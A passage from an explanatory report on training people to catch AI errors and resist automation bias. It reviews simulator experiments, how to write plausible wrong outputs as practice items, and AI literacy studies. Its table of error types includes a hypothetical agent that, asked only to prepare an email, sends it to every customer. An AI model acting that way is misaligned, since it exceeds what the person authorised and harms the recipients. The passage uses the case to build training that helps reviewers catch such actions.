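Bahner and colleagues then ran a counterpart to that experiment, using missed alarms in training instead of wrong diagnoses. They recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who ignored the instructions. On the first day the students spent four hours learning to find and repair faults by hand. On the second day they trained with the aid for three twenty-minute periods, during which ten faults occurred. The aid caught all ten for half of the students and missed two for the other half. The students wrote down every fault they noticed, and the experimenter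 used these records to give them feedback after each period, so that they would learn of any missed alarm.

The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth, handled two more, missed the thirteenth and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last.

In the quiet periods before the first nine faults, students who had been exposed to automation failures in training opened about 19 readings a minute, while those who had only been warned opened about 14. When the aid first missed an alarm, 2 of the 11 exposed students (18.2%) overlooked the fault, compared with 8 of the 10 who had only been warned (80%). At the second missed alarm, the rates were similar, at 18.2% and 22.2%.

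The gap vanished at the second missed alarm because the other students had improved, having now been through a missed alarm themselves. The exposed students did no worse than at the first, so the vanishing gap is not a sign that the training wore off. Exposure in training let students learn this in the classroom instead of on the job. That hardly matters in AutoCAMS, where the cabin is simulated, but the Patriot crews' first failure in the 2003 war was shooting down a British aircraft.

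The warned students could also catch up quickly because a missed fault in AutoCAMS soon becomes visible as the readings drift out of range. In a benefits office, nobody may notice for weeks that a claim never produced a draft. Clerks who had only been warned would probably go on missing such claims for much longer than the students missed faults.

### Protection against one type of failure

Training with missed alarms did not improve how students handled diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60% of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis. At the last fault, 74% of all students followed the wrong diagnosis, and these students were split almost evenly between the groups.

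The even split is weaker evidence than it looks, because by then the warned students had also experienced two missed alarms. The comparison over the first nine faults is cleaner, since the aid had not yet failed in the test, and it shows no difference in how the groups checked diagnoses. The 74% figure is also remarkable because most of the students accepted the aid's diagnosis even though it had missed an alarm at the previous fault.

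Students who overlooked a missed alarm were no more likely than the others to follow the wrong diagnosis. Checking habits, however, did predict who would follow it. Over the first nine faults, students who later caught the wrong diagnosis opened 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who followed it.

Bahner and colleagues regard this specificity as healthy, because a person who can tell a system's weak functions from its strong ones is closer to trusting it the right amount. They contrast it with an earlier finding by Muir and Moray that distrust spreads from one function to another. Researchers studying simple warning systems also distinguish relying on the system when it is silent from complying when it gives a warning. For trainers, though, the specificity means that a course covering only one function will leave people vulnerable to failures in the others.

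### One early wrong diagnosis

Reichenbach and colleagues ran the largest of the Berlin experiments, with 88 engineering students. To take part, each student had to pass a 45-minute test of finding and managing faults by hand. The students then did a short practice trial with the aid, in which every diagnosis was correct, and were warned to check each one before confirming it.

The experimenters then divided the students into four groups of 22. Two groups began the working session with a wrong diagnosis, and the other two did not. Within each pair, one group then had 5 correct diagnoses and the other had 20. After that, the aid gave everyone a wrong diagnosis. The experimenters had told all the students to expect five blocks of work, so nobody could guess that the end was near. The table shows how many students followed the final wrong diagnosis.

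| Earlier experience | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong diagnosis at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |
| None | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20.4%) |

The overall difference is statistically significant by the paper's test, but only barely by a stricter two-sided exact test on the totals, which gives a p-value slightly below 0.05. One more error among the exposed students would have raised it above 0.05.

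The checking data suggest that the protection lasts. Across all four blocks of the longer session, students who had met the early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, against 92.0% for the others, and did not take significantly longer to check them. Neither group's checking declined significantly. In the table, the exposed group had only one error fewer than the unexposed group after 20 correct diagnoses, but these numbers are too small to show whether the protection had faded.

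The students' trust in the aid fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, while their checking stayed almost complete. A trainer who only asked them how much they trusted the aid would have wrongly concluded that the lesson was wearing off.

The experiment is only indirect evidence for a training course, because the early failure came at the start of the working session, not in training. It suggests that a single failure can be enough. In the simulation, the alarm stays red after a wrong repair, so people were sure to recognise the failure. A plausible wrong output in an office usually comes with no such signal.

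### Looking but not seeing

Eleven of the 88 students followed the final wrong diagnosis. Six had skipped some of the readings they needed to show that the aid was wrong. The other five had opened all of those readings but still confirmed the diagnosis.

To find out why, the experimenters stopped the simulation as soon as each student had decided, and asked which readings they had opened and what those readings had shown. Four of the five couldn't answer correctly. Three said the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but it had been much lower. Only one of the five knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he couldn't explain clearly why he had followed it anyway. Of the 77 students who caught the error, only four had similar trouble remembering.

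Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing". A driver can make the same mistake by glancing in the mirror before changing lanes, failing to notice a motorcycle, and pulling out in front of it.

The questionnaire alone can't prove this, because the students answered it after they had decided. They may have read the gauge properly and then remembered it in a way that fitted their decision. An earlier experiment by Manzey and colleagues provides better evidence, because it measured how long students spent on each reading. Forty-two students worked with one of three versions of the aid. All had been given a warning, but none had experienced failures in training. Depending on the version, between 36% and 50% followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis. Of these 18 students, 11 had opened all the necessary readings. Students who caught the error spent much longer on each reading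 than they did when the aid was right, presumably because they noticed that something didn't fit. Those who missed it spent no longer than usual. Another 14 students had no aid, and 13 of them diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the fault was well within the students' ability.

Before a trainee approves a draft, the instructor should therefore sometimes ask what one of the documents said, even if the trainee opened them all. None of the Berlin experiments tested whether such questions reduce the error, but the questions would at least reveal it.

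### A test one week later

The Berlin studies that trained people on failures tested them within hours. A later experiment tested its 45 participants a week after training. They had trained for three and a half hours on a simulated process control task, with automation that detected and repaired faults. The automation was fully reliable for one group, gave wrong diagnoses for a second, and missed faults for a third. In the three-hour test, all participants encountered both a missed fault and a wrong diagnosis.

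People who had trained on missed faults showed very high automation bias when they met the wrong diagnosis. The result held after a delay, and it fits Bahner and colleagues' finding that the effects of training were specific to the kind of failure experienced. A more worrying explanation is that this training increases the bias. Trainees who see automation miss some faults, but correctly diagnose every fault it reports, may learn to accept every diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues' data don't support this explanation, since their exposed students checked diagnoses about as much as the others did, but the groups were too small to rule it out.

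The training had also produced different levels of trust, but these differences disappeared during the test. As in the experiment with 88 students, the trust people reported after a failure did not reliably predict what would last.

Across the groups, wrong diagnoses led to far more errors from automation bias than missed faults did. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*. At the first failure after a run of correct operation, wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice did. They studied first failures, not training, so their result shows which failure is more dangerous but not how to prepare people for it. The pattern did not hold in Bahner and colleagues' experiment, where 80% of the warned students overlooked the first missed alarm, which is at least as bad as the 74% who followed the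 wrong diagnosis.

Still, a trainer with little time should probably spend more of it on wrong advice than on missing advice. When the system gives no advice, a person who notices the problem has to work it out from the evidence, whereas wrong advice supplies a ready answer that the person has to find a reason to reject. AI systems that draft decisions, reports or code mostly fail by producing wrong answers, although the course still needs to include silent failures such as the stuck claim.

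### Can training prevent automation bias?

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. That is hard to reconcile with a fall in overlooked faults from 80% to 18.2%. Parasuraman and Manzey, who wrote the paper, must have known about the Berlin work, because Manzey took part in it.

The disagreement is partly about the word "prevent". The review is right if preventing the error means that nobody makes it any more. Two of Bahner and colleagues' 11 exposed students overlooked the first missed alarm, and 2 of the 44 students who met an early wrong diagnosis followed a later wrong one. But the experiments contradict the stronger claim that training makes no useful difference.

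The review's evidence about instructions is much stronger. The students who followed wrong diagnoses or didn't notice when the aid failed to raise an alarm had all heard that it could fail, most of them shortly before the test. An AI literacy course that only lists a system's weaknesses would give students the same, perhaps longer, kind of warning.

Manzey himself does not seem to think the review rules out failure exposure. Two years later, he and his colleagues suggested letting operators experience failures when training them to work with automated aids, and cited the review and their own experiments in support. The sweeping sentence is therefore best read as a conclusion about warnings and ordinary practice.

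The evidence on the other side is uneven. The result for missed alarms is large and comes from failures that the experimenters built into the training. The result for wrong diagnoses is smaller and close to the limit of statistical significance, and the failure came after training had ended. Experiencing a failure probably reduces automation bias for that type of failure, at least for a few hours, but it is unknown whether the effect lasts through a year of real work.

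### From students to working supervisors

The participants in the Berlin experiments were engineering students, mostly men in their twenties. They resemble the people who might one day run a control room, but they had only days of experience with the system, while a real operator has years. They also had no quotas, supervisors or angry customers to deal with. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that laboratory experiments have only hours to reproduce what develops over months at work. Over those months, complacency may grow much stronger and the memory of one failure in training may fade.

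The share of people who followed the first wrong diagnosis they met also varied widely between experiments that used versions of the same simulation. It was about 20% in the study with 88 students, 36% to 50% in the one with three versions of the aid, and 74% in the one on missed alarms. These differences are as large as most of the training effects. The students with the lowest rate had passed a practical test of working without the aid, so better manual skill may partly explain the differences, but the experiments weren't designed to test that.

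AutoCAMS is also unusually easy to check. A person can get a definite answer in a few clicks, and the log can record whether they looked. A reviewer with a ten-page AI-written memo may have to spend an hour on a single claim and still be unsure. Exposure to failures can give that reviewer a reason to check, but it won't make the check quicker, and even a well-trained person will skip checking if it takes too much work.

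These experiments provide little evidence about under-reliance. Each student in the study of 88 saw one or two wrong diagnoses, too few to estimate discrimination, and Reichenbach and colleagues do not report how often exposed students rejected correct ones. In AutoCAMS, more checking should improve discrimination because the readings show whether a diagnosis is correct. Where the evidence is ambiguous, the same exposure might only make people more suspicious, as course A did for the imaginary benefits clerk.

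### Designing the exposure

The clearest lesson is to show trainees every type of failure they are supposed to catch. Bahner and colleagues recommend covering each function of the system and the ways it can fail. They compared only an alarm with a diagnosis, so their results don't show how finely a trainer needs to divide the types. Catching an AI system citing a letter that doesn't exist may or may not prepare someone to notice an outdated income limit. A practical solution is to group failures by the check that reveals them. For the benefits clerk, one group is failures found by comparing a draft with the payslip, another is those found by opening the cited documents, and a third is those found by comparing the claims received with the drafts produced.

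Trainees also have to notice the failure, or they will take it for another success. Bahner and colleagues used written records and feedback after every twenty minutes to make failures clear to trainees, and in the study with 88 students the red alarm alerted them. In office work, the trainer has to point out the failures, for example by asking trainees to list every problem they find and then going through the ones they missed.

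Once trainees know the system has failed, they should work out the right answer themselves and find where the system went wrong. Students in all these experiments had learned to diagnose faults by hand, and after a wrong repair they had to find the real cause before the alarm would clear. The evidence for this rule is indirect, because none of the experiments compared this approach with simply showing people the answer. But supervisors who have never decided a claim without the system have little to compare its draft with, so showing them failures may make them suspicious of the system without teaching them to judge its drafts.

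After a failure, the system should work correctly again for a while. In the study with 88 students, trust recovered over a run of correct diagnoses while careful checking continued, which is close to what a trainer wants. If a session ends on a failure, trainees return to work when their trust is lowest. None of the experiments tested different endings, so this too is only a reasonable inference.

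A session for benefits clerks might therefore begin with claims that they decide by hand. They would then review three blocks of twenty AI-drafted decisions. In the first block, after several good drafts, one cites a letter that isn't in the file. After more good drafts, the system produces no draft for one claim. At the end of the block, the instructor compares the trainee's list of failures with the actual list, and the trainee decides the affected claims again from the documents. The second block uses other failures from the office's list. The third contains at most one bad draft, and the instructor tells the trainees how often the system fails in real work. Without that figure, they might expect a failure in every block and reject too many drafts.

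The instructor shouldn't announce when the failures will come. The Berlin students knew that failures were possible but not when to expect them, and those in the study with 88 students also didn't know when the session would end. Pilots who train in flight simulators often know what is coming, which makes the practice less like a real event.

The experiments don't show how often training should be repeated. The longest delay before testing was a week, and the training in that experiment had at best a mixed effect. To find out how long the effects of its own training last, an office could test some clerks after one month and others after six, using new drafts with different failures of the same types, and count both missed errors and false alarms.

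## Writing wrong outputs that look right

Someone has to write the bad drafts for a session like the one for benefits clerks. Each practice item has an output from the system, the evidence a trainee can check it against, and an answer key. The output is the hardest of these to write, because an absurd one doesn't teach trainees to catch plausible errors, and if nothing in the file contradicts it, they can only guess. Researchers have written many wrong outputs to test people, but the studies discussed below didn't compare ways of writing them. The procedure therefore combines researchers' methods with trainers' experience.

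### From a logged error to a practice item

1. Start with an error the system has really made, if the records contain a suitable one.
2. Otherwise, take a correct output and change one fact, step, source or assumption.
3. Have two experts confirm that the result is wrong and that the evidence available to the trainee shows it.
4. Try the item on competent people who haven't seen it before.
5. Discard it if everyone catches the error or no one does.

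The corrected drafts and re-decided claims behind the failure list are the best source of real errors. An office with no history can use public records. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes a database of more than 1,400 cases in which courts dealt with AI errors, kept by Damien Charlotin of the business school HEC Paris. A law trainer could take items directly from it, but it contains only errors that somebody caught, so it probably has too many invented citations and too few subtle misreadings.

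Researchers often use the second method. In a trial reported by NEJM Clinician, experimenters inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's suggestions about six fictitious patients. Physicians who could consult the altered suggestions scored lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who could consult error-free ones, although all 44 had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. AARC's *Don't Believe Everything Medical AI Tells You* (2026) describes another team that added a fabricated recommendation to real hospital discharge summaries, to test language models rather than people.

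Changing only one thing keeps the scoring clear, because when a trainee rejects a draft with three faults, the scorer can't tell which ones the trainee saw. The writer then has to make the rest of the output consistent with the change. If a draft states the wrong wage but keeps the decision based on the right one, trainees can catch the contradiction without opening the file.

A language model can rewrite outputs to make them wrong. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), students built chatbots, and a second model graded each chatbot's settings for clarity, specificity and coherence. If any grade was low, the system rewrote the chatbot's reply to be materially wrong while keeping its style and fluency. The students saw no sign of this. The method produces errors with little effort, but no expert checks each one before a student sees it. It also links errors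 to poor instructions, so students could conclude that a well-instructed chatbot is always right.

The rule that an expert should check the wrong answers comes from practice. eLearning Industry, a trade publication for training designers, advises that a senior technician or product specialist should usually write them and that someone with equal knowledge should review them. It calls this review the most under-priced part of the work. The experts should decide the case from the evidence before they see the altered output, since it may sway them too. A mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, provides good evidence for that precaution. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the supposed AI suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figure fell from 79.7% to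 19.8%.

The same numbers are a reason to choose pilot readers who resemble the trainees. Nearly all the newcomers may miss an item that half of the senior staff catch. The pilot should also include a few people who get the evidence without the system's output. If they can't reach the right answer, the item tests knowledge they lack, and practice at checking outputs won't teach it.

Even a small pilot can reject good items if every reader must catch the error. If 80% of competent clerks would catch an error, the chance that all five pilot readers catch it is 0.8^5, or about 33%. With ten readers, it falls to about 11%. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who reviewed an AI judge of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct outputs.

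An item that nobody catches is worth reviewing before the trainer discards it. If the file doesn't contain the evidence needed to spot the error, the item is unfair. But if the evidence is there and every competent reader missed it, the office has found a failure that its reviewers can't currently catch. The trainer can use that item as a demonstration and report the problem to whoever designs the screens.

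### Which errors get through

*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 111 medical students answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The students had finished their basic courses but hadn't started their main hospital placements. One group saw no explanations, another saw correct AI-generated ones, and a third saw misleading ones of similar length and format. The misleading explanations often used accurate premises to support a wrong conclusion.

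Students answered 21% of the questions correctly without explanations, 23% with correct explanations and 9% with misleading ones, according to Solan's news report (2026). With misleading explanations, 70% of the wrong answers were the option the explanation supported. That option works out at about 64% of all answers, compared with about 20% without explanations. A student who checked only the premises would often have found nothing wrong, so a practice set should include items whose stated facts are all true but whose conclusion doesn't follow.

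The trial is weaker evidence about supervisors than it first appears. A score of 21% is about what guessing would produce on questions with five options, so most of these students probably didn't know the material and had little to compare the explanation with. Correct explanations also barely helped, which is odd, because students who picked the promoted option 64% of the time when it was wrong should have gained a great deal from explanations that promoted the right one. Perhaps the correct explanations pointed to their answers less plainly. Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, link the lack of benefit to evidence that fluent, ready-made answers can leave learners with shallower knowledge, but that doesn't explain why the wrong explanations were so effective. The researchers themselves warn that using only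 fully correct and fully wrong explanations may exaggerate the effect.

The most persuasive misleading explanations led 82% of students to choose the promoted option, while weaker ones led 42% to do so, even though the researchers had standardised the explanations' length and format. Writers probably can't judge an item's difficulty by reading it, which is the best argument for a pilot. Students who saw misleading explanations were about equally confident in their right and wrong answers, so trainees may see no reason to ask about the drafts they wrongly approved.

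In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) used much more visible errors. They showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers one student's exercise, a list labelling each of its five answers as correct or incorrect, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The exercise had either four correct answers, which made the fair mark 8, or one, which made it 2. They told some teachers that the proposed mark came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI system, then asked the teachers to give their own.

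When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers' own marks were on average 1.4 points away from the fair mark if the proposal was labelled as a colleague's and 1.6 points away if it was labelled as the AI's. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated this gap at 0.3 points, or 22%. When the proposed mark was too generous, the averages were 1.9 points for the colleague label and 1.8 for the AI label, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

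The paper emphasises the harsh AI marks, but teachers ended up further from the fair mark when the proposal was generous, whoever made it. A trainer who wrote only harsh errors would miss that. In the benefits office, the practice set should include drafts that pay too much as well as drafts that pay too little. (Some of the distance may reflect teachers' own ideas about marking, such as giving credit for effort.)

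The paper's explanation for the harsh result is less convincing. It says teachers left the AI's low mark closer to 5 because they thought the AI was competent, but it also reports that they rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both situations.

Its method is still worth copying. Goulas and colleagues kept the proposed mark at 5 throughout and made it wrong by changing the student's answers. An item writer can likewise leave a real draft unchanged and replace a document in the file, so that no clumsy edit reveals the error. The researchers also asked ChatGPT-4o to grade exercises and checked that their invented errors resembled the model's mistakes.

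In a classroom exercise described in *Before You Trust the Output*, a law teacher, Emily, gave students twenty minutes to correct a legal brief. It contained five invented citations, five misused real cases, one distorted legal doctrine, about five facts that the record didn't support, and several tone problems. On average, students caught about two invented citations and one misused case. Document-checking tools caught all ten citation problems but missed everything else. This was one class and one brief, and Emily doesn't report how many correct passages the students changed. Still, the result suggests running the office's own checking tools on the practice items first, and spending more of the trainees' time on the errors those tools miss.

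### Types of error to cover

The table gives a starting set for text, code and recommendations. The examples are invented unless the notes below it say otherwise.

| Type of error | Example | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | A legal brief cites a judgment that doesn't exist | Look up the judgment in the court's records |
| Misused source | A report cites a real study for the opposite of what it found | Read the cited passage |
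| Right answer to the wrong question | Asked for refunds paid in March, a program counts refunds requested in March | Compare the program's date filter with the request |
| Outdated rule | A letter gives last year's deadline for appeals | Look up the current rule |
| Missing exception | A program sets a renewal date by adding 1 to the year, and fails on 29 February | Run it with that date |
| Correct steps, wrong premise | A recommended dose is right for 70 kilograms, but the patient weighs 70 pounds | Read the unit on the chart |
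| Omitted finding | A summary of a scan report leaves out a new blood clot | Compare the summary with the report line by line |
| Missing context | New code works but duplicates a function the company already has | Search the existing code for the same function |
| Inappropriate tone | A reply to a bereaved customer is accurate and cheerful | Read it as the recipient would |
| Inappropriate action | Asked to prepare an email, an agent sends it to every customer | Compare the planned action with what the person authorised |

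*Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* reports the omitted clot as a real error by a language model. It also describes a model that knew the patient's age and history and added a rib fracture that the radiology report didn't confirm. This kind of error is hard to catch because the invented detail is what a reader would expect. The duplicated function comes from a software practitioner quoted by Senior Executive, who says the problem was hard to spot because every version worked perfectly.

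No experiment shows that these are the right categories, and an office should use its own list of failures where it differs from this one. Either list needs several items for each type, because if the only outdated rule in the set is the deadline for appeals, trainees may learn to check only that deadline.

### One item from start to finish

This invented item for the benefits clerk uses correct steps with a wrong premise. The office pays housing benefit to people who earn less than €250 a week. The claimant's file contains one payslip for €1,040, and the system's original draft is correct:

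> Your pay of €1,040 a month equals €240 a week. This is below the €250 limit, so you qualify for housing benefit.

The item writer changes the pay period and carries the change through:

> Your pay of €1,040 every four weeks equals €260 a week. This is above the limit of €250, so you do not qualify for housing benefit.

The mistake is easy to believe because some employers do pay every four weeks and the arithmetic is correct. To find the error, the clerk has to notice that the payslip covers 1 to 31 March and recalculate the weekly pay as €1,040 × 12 ÷ 52 = €240.

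Two experienced clerks decide the claim from the file without seeing either draft. Both should reach €240 and confirm that nothing else in the file, such as a second job, would justify a refusal. Ten other clerks then review the item mixed in with ordinary drafts. If six of them catch the error, the item stays in the set.

A trainee who approves the draft gets this feedback:

> The payslip covers 1 to 31 March, so €1,040 is a month's pay, but the draft treated it as four weeks' pay. The claimant earns €240 a week and qualifies for housing benefit. The draft's division was correct, so repeating the sum would not have revealed the mistake. Reading the dates on the payslip before checking an income figure helps catch this kind of error.

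A trainee who rejected the draft because it sounded unfriendly gets the same feedback and no credit for catching the error. If a trainee opened the payslip but still approved the draft, the instructor first asks which dates the payslip covered.

The item also needs a correct twin, in which the draft has the same wording but the payslip covers the 28 days from 3 to 30 March and the refusal is right. Trainees who have only learned to distrust the words "every four weeks" will reject it. Twins take little effort to write, and they let the instructor score how well trainees tell correct drafts from wrong ones.

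### Obvious errors and trust

Some easy items help beginners understand what they are looking for, but too many could do harm. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) ran two experiments on what happens when an automated aid fails at something its users find easy. People searched for targets with the aid's help. In the first experiment, the aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. In the second, it produced either misses or false alarms, on difficult trials alone or on both easy and difficult trials.

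People who saw the aid make easy errors trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials. Their decision threshold shifted, and they performed worse overall than people who saw only difficult errors. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

People seem to have reasoned that an aid that fails at an easy task must be worse at a hard one. That is reasonable to assume about a colleague, but different tasks may be hard for a computer. A clerk who sees a misspelled name in a draft may start to doubt its income calculations, although spelling and arithmetic may have little to do with each other. The experiments measured trust while people worked with an aid, not after a training course, so the risk from easy practice items is an inference. The inference is strong enough to justify keeping such items few and early, and telling trainees what the system does well.

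Subtle errors can also destroy trust. An eLearning Industry article describes a worker at a parts counter whose lookup tool gave him a part number that was close but wrong. A contractor had to drive forty minutes back to exchange the part, and the worker never opened the tool again. Drawing on one trainer's experience, the article argues that workers in the trades give up on a tool after one bad answer far more often than they trust it too much.

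### How many wrong items, and when to reveal them

Training with a realistic share of wrong items takes a lot of time. If 5% of drafts are wrong, a trainee has to review 200 to meet ten errors, which takes ten hours at three minutes each. At 25%, it takes 40 drafts and two hours. Researchers often use a share close to the higher figure. In the mammogram experiment, 12 of the 50 suggestions were wrong, and in *EduPanel* about a quarter of the experts' ratings concerned planted errors. Those shares suit an experiment, but neither study tested whether they are good for learning. A sensible course would begin near a quarter and end near the real rate, so that trainees don't return to work rejecting outputs as readily as they did in training.

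The correct drafts need as much care as the wrong ones. If every correct draft is well written and every wrong one is slightly awkward, trainees will learn to look for awkwardness. Deep Paper, a site that summarises research, describes an experiment in which radiologists judged an AI system's answers and its explanations separately. Including right answers with poor explanations and wrong answers with convincing ones in the practice set stops trainees from using polish as a guide. The order should be irregular, with some long runs of correct drafts. The mammogram experiment opened with ten correct suggestions to establish the system's credibility, and a trainer can do the same before the first error.

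Early in a course, it makes sense to reveal the answer after each item, while the trainee still remembers what they looked at. Later, the instructor should wait until the end of a block, because immediate answers let trainees count the errors so far and guess whether another is due. Real work also rarely provides such prompt feedback. This advice is a judgement, since none of these studies compared the two timings.

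eLearning Industry recommends that every exercise end with the trainee correcting the mistake and seeing the right answer last, so that they don't remember the wrong version instead. It also advises against putting deliberate errors in life-safety material, such as the rating of a respirator. That is sensible for people who are still learning the correct procedure, but as a general rule it would prevent pilots and missile crews from practising on the errors that matter most. Trainers can instead save those exercises for people who have shown that they know the right answer, and keep every copy of the exercises out of the live system.

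The items also go out of date. An update may remove an error trainees have practised on and introduce one nobody has seen, so the trainer should compare the set with the office's latest logged errors after each major update. Some items will need replacing even if the system stays the same, because trainees tell each other about the ones they got wrong.

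## Teaching people where an AI system goes wrong

Practice items show trainees one error at a time. It might be quicker to tell trainees where errors are likely, so they know which outputs to check closely. A trainer could give a general lesson on the limits of AI, or describe the error patterns of the system the trainees will supervise. The slowest option is to have trainees judge outputs one by one and tell them each time whether they were right. None of the experiments below compared these three methods with each other, so any ranking of them relies on separate studies with different people and tasks.

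### Four minutes of reading

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested the simplest kind of general lesson on 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. They randomly assigned 19 students to read a text on how ChatGPT works, what mistakes it makes and how to use it well, with screenshots of real mistakes. The other 17 read only a brief introduction to ChatGPT. The first group spent an average of 4.3 minutes reading, and the second group 0.9 minutes.

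The students then solved eight maths puzzles meant for pupils four or five years younger. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution, and half of these solutions were wrong. Students could use ChatGPT's answer or choose a different one. Puppart and Aru chose wrong solutions that looked trustworthy at first but contained mistakes a careful reader could find. In one, ChatGPT calculated that an object weighed −200 grams, and 19 of the 36 students accepted its answer.

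| | Read the lesson | Read only the introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Right answers rejected | 36.8% | 19.1% |
| *d′*, calculated from these averages | 0.37 | 0.73 |

Only the difference in rejected right answers was statistically significant. Puppart and Aru find this hard to explain because, they argue, a lesson that simply put students off ChatGPT should also have reduced over-reliance. But the students who read the lesson did reject slightly more of the wrong answers, and the study was too small to detect a difference of that size. The most likely explanation is that the lesson, like course A for the imaginary benefits clerk, made students more suspicious without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

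The experiment is too small to show that such lessons are useless. On the reported figures, the 95% confidence interval for the lesson's effect on the share of wrong answers people accepted runs from a fall of about 27 percentage points to a rise of about 13. Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which a short text reduced over-reliance. Morrill and Noetel's five-minute text also reduced under-reliance. People who read Chiang and Yin's text learned that the AI performed worse on unfamiliar data, so they knew when to be suspicious. That may be why this text worked better than a list of everything that can go wrong.

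Puppart and Aru left out five students who had spent less than thirty seconds on the lesson. Excluding them is reasonable for testing whether the text works on people who read it, but an employer who emails it to all staff will also have to count those who don't read it.

Students who spent longer deciding about ChatGPT's answers rejected more of them, whether the answers were right or wrong, so the result is not a clear argument for telling trainees to slow down.

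### A workshop with some practice

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from a two-hour workshop. The study compared 76 French pupils aged about 13 to 15 who had attended the workshop with 40 from the same school who hadn't. The workshop explained how language models generate text and why a fluent answer can be wrong. Then, in small groups, the pupils received a task and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would get a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary.

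Two days later, all 116 pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half the prompts left out information the chatbot needed. Nobody told the pupils this. Pupils who had attended the workshop used 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% for the others. Both groups used most of the complete prompts (74.4% and 79.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance). When pupils did use an incomplete prompt, those from the workshop asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time and the others 27.9%. The workshop group's judgements of whether the chatbot had answered correctly also depended more on how good the prompt was, as they should. Their final answers were modestly better, scoring 11.4 points out of 20 against 10.3.

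The workshop doesn't seem to have made pupils much better at telling complete prompts from incomplete ones. Their mean *d′* was 0.53, against 0.28 for the others, which wasn't a significant difference. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop instead made pupils readier to act when they noticed a problem. It may also have taught them how to act. Among pupils who hadn't attended, replacing a complete prompt with their own wording was associated with final answers about 4 points worse, but there was no such drop among workshop pupils.

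The groups may have differed from the start, because the school's timetable determined which classes attended the workshop. The researchers also had to leave out 27 pupils who attended but missed the test. If those pupils were weaker or less interested than their classmates, leaving them out made the workshop look more effective than it was.

The task was also easier than a supervisor's in one respect, because a pupil could find what was missing from a prompt by comparing it with the exercise sheet. Catching a plausible wrong output usually requires evidence from elsewhere, and Clerc and colleagues deliberately excluded checking facts against outside sources from their study. Practice may explain why the workshop did better than the Estonian text, but the workshop was also about thirty times longer and tested younger pupils on a different task.

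### Twenty hours of training for doctors

The 44 physicians in the trial with altered ChatGPT suggestions had far more training, a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. DecenTrialz's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration, lists hands-on practice in prompting and evaluation as a training requirement.

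In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors had 75 minutes for six cases and could use their usual references as well as the AI's suggestions. For half the doctors, the suggestions were altered to include errors in three of the cases. Three physicians who didn't know which doctors had received the errors then scored everyone's reasoning.

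Doctors offered error-free suggestions scored 84.9% on average, and those offered flawed ones scored 73.3%. Statistical adjustment widened the gap to 14 percentage points. The first group named the right diagnosis as most likely in 90.5% of cases and the second in 76.1%. These averages understate the effect of the errors, because half of the cases in the second group contained no error. If both groups did equally well on those, the unadjusted gap in the other three cases was about 23 points. Using ChatGPT was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted it.

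Doctors in the trial remained vulnerable to flawed suggestions after twenty hours of training, but we can't tell whether the training helped because every doctor had taken the course. If untrained doctors would have scored 60% with the flawed suggestions, the course prevented about half of the damage. If they would have scored 73%, it prevented none. Measuring the training's effect would require four groups, with trained and untrained doctors each split between error-free and flawed suggestions.

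The study also doesn't show that the problem is specific to AI, because no doctor in it received bad advice from a person. In an experiment described in *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, physicians judged X-rays with advice labeled as coming from either an AI or a human. They were all susceptible to wrong advice, whichever label it carried. Teaching doctors about language models may therefore miss part of the problem, which is that people find it hard to set aside a confident suggestion once they have seen it. The same article points out that doctors who consult a colleague have often looked at the case already and can argue back. Those habits may protect them more than a lecture on how ChatGPT works would.

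### Warnings attached to each case

If a general course leaves people vulnerable, one alternative is to tell them which outputs look doubtful as they decide. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 72 doctors who had also received AI training. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with optional suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the suggestions contained serious deliberate errors.

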